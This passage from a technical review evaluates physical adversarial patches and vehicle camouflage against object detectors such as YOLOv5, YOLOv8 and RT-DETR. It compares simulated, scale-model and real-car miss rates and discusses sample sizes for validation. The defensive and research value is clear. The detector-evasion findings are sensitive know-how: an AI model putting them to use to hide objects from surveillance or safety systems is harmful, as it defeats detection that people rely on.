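The validation of AdvScene used an image classifier rather than a detector, and counted an attack as successful if the classifier returned one wrong label chosen in advance. Hiding an object from YOLOv8 or RT-DETR requires every correct box to disappear, and errors in the reconstruction could affect that outcome differently. The comparison supports AdvScene for predicting how patches affect this classifier at short range, but its accuracy for the two detectors has not been measured.

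The overlay's failure does not carry over directly to *REAP* either. Yuan and Zhang explain that their overlay kept too much of the patch's frontal appearance at wide angles. *REAP* should narrow the patch correctly because it fits each patch to the outline of a sign in a real photograph. *REAP* may still get gloss, print colours and shadows wrong, and AdvScene does not model changes in these either.

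### A camouflaged full-size car

Di, Cai and colleagues (March 2026) compare simulated images, a scale model and a real car in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?* They covered a Peugeot 307 with matte film carrying a pattern that earlier work had optimised against YOLOv3. They parked the car facing north, south, east and west in turn. For each direction, they photographed it while walking around it at a short and a long distance, and from a roof about two storeys up. This gave 394 images with and without the camouflage.

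Making and fitting the film took about a week, so the researchers could not take matched pairs. The table shows the percentage of cars missed at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

| Detector | Clean | Camouflaged | Recall drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.87 | 17.00 | 13.13 |
| YOLOv8 | 4.66 | 10.50 | 5.84 |
| YOLO11 | 4.39 | 7.35 | 2.96 |
| RT-DETR | 0.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| SSD | 14.10 | 12.70 | −1.40 |
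| Faster R-CNN | 13.60 | 10.40 | −3.20 |

The YOLOv5 result is fairly good evidence of an effect. If half of the images were clean and all were independent, the 95 percent interval for its recall drop would be about 7 to 19 points. The changes for YOLO11, RT-DETR, SSD and Faster R-CNN are small enough to be due to chance. Di and colleagues suggest that the week between the two sets may partly explain why SSD and Faster R-CNN had higher recall with the patch. If that delay could lower one detector's miss rate by 3 points, it could also raise another's by the same amount.

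They also compare the real car with the earlier simulation and a 1:24 scale model. Each cell in the next table shows the percentage missed without and with the camouflage, then the drop in recall in percentage points.

| Test | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 28.78 to 59.50 (30.7) | 29.20 to 63.20 (34.0) | 13.09 to 63.27 (50.2) |
| Scale model | 31.56 to 19.84 (−11.7) | 39.66 to 47.29 (7.6) | 32.78 to 62.78 (30.0) |
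| Real car | 3.87 to 17.00 (13.1) | 4.66 to 10.50 (5.8) | 0.00 to 2.50 (2.5) |

Di and colleagues describe the camouflage's effect as weakening steadily from simulation to scale model to real car. This fits the results for YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, but YOLOv5 missed the scale model less often with camouflage than without it. They report that the effect on YOLOv5 was about 60 percent smaller on the real car than in simulation. The reduction was 83 percent for YOLOv8 and 95 percent for RT-DETR.

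Besides printing and outdoor light, changes to the pattern could also have contributed to the difference. The designers had optimised the pattern for a different car, so Di and colleagues had to stretch, cut and enlarge it to fit the Peugeot. YOLOv5 also missed 29 percent of clean cars in simulation but 4 percent in the real photographs, so the simulated views were probably harder or the simulated car less convincing. To isolate the effect of moving from simulation to a physical car, the researchers would have to render the altered pattern on a model of the Peugeot, from the same views as the photographs.

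Although the capture plan covered many views, the paper does not list miss rates by direction, distance or height. It describes 26 drone photographs from directly above in which detectors labelled the camouflaged car as a snowboard, a mobile phone or a bottle. Di and colleagues conclude that the camouflage is especially effective from overhead, where the patterned roof is prominent and the wheels are hidden. This is plausible, but they give no miss rate for clean cars photographed by the drone, and in Liang and colleagues' simulated tests YOLOv3 already had trouble with normally painted cars at an elevation of 60°.

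The lack of a clean baseline also weakens Di and colleagues' conclusion about evening light. In 200 further photographs taken between late afternoon and twilight, YOLOv5 missed 7.6 percent of camouflaged cars, compared with 17 percent by day. They infer that dim light hides the fine pattern and weakens the camouflage. But SSD missed no camouflaged cars in the evening, even though it had missed 14.1 percent of clean cars by day. The evening photographs must therefore have been easier for SSD for some reason other than a weaker pattern, such as a shorter distance or a better angle. Photographs of clean cars from the same evening would have shown how much of the change came from the camouflage.

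### Photographs needed to check a simulation

A simulator can render thousands of images, so almost all of the chance error in a comparison with reality comes from the photographs. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) tested printed patterns viewed from almost directly above. The success rate was 0.121 in simulation, and the physical test put an upper limit of 0.133 on the real rate. The paper correctly concludes that its physical sample is too small to reveal a gap between the two. As few as 21 independent images with no successes would give a 95 percent upper limit of 0.133, and that result would be compatible with a true rate of either zero or 0.121.

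Measuring a physical recall drop to within 10 points can take more than 100 clean and 100 patched photographs from independent setups. Few teams could do this at every view, so it makes sense to measure only a few. These should include the widest angle and longest distance that matter in use, because in the validation of AdvScene, AdvScene's largest errors were at long range and the overlay's largest error was at a wide angle.

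Even if a simulation agrees with physical tests for one patch, it may not pick the best of several. Woo and Lee found that strips on the ground around a car were the most effective arrangement in digital tests, lowering the detector's object score by up to 85.51 percent. In physical tests, a patch on the car's roof did better, which they attribute to its more consistent visibility. Testers who use a simulation to choose between patches should therefore photograph at least the two leading candidates, with clean images from the same views.
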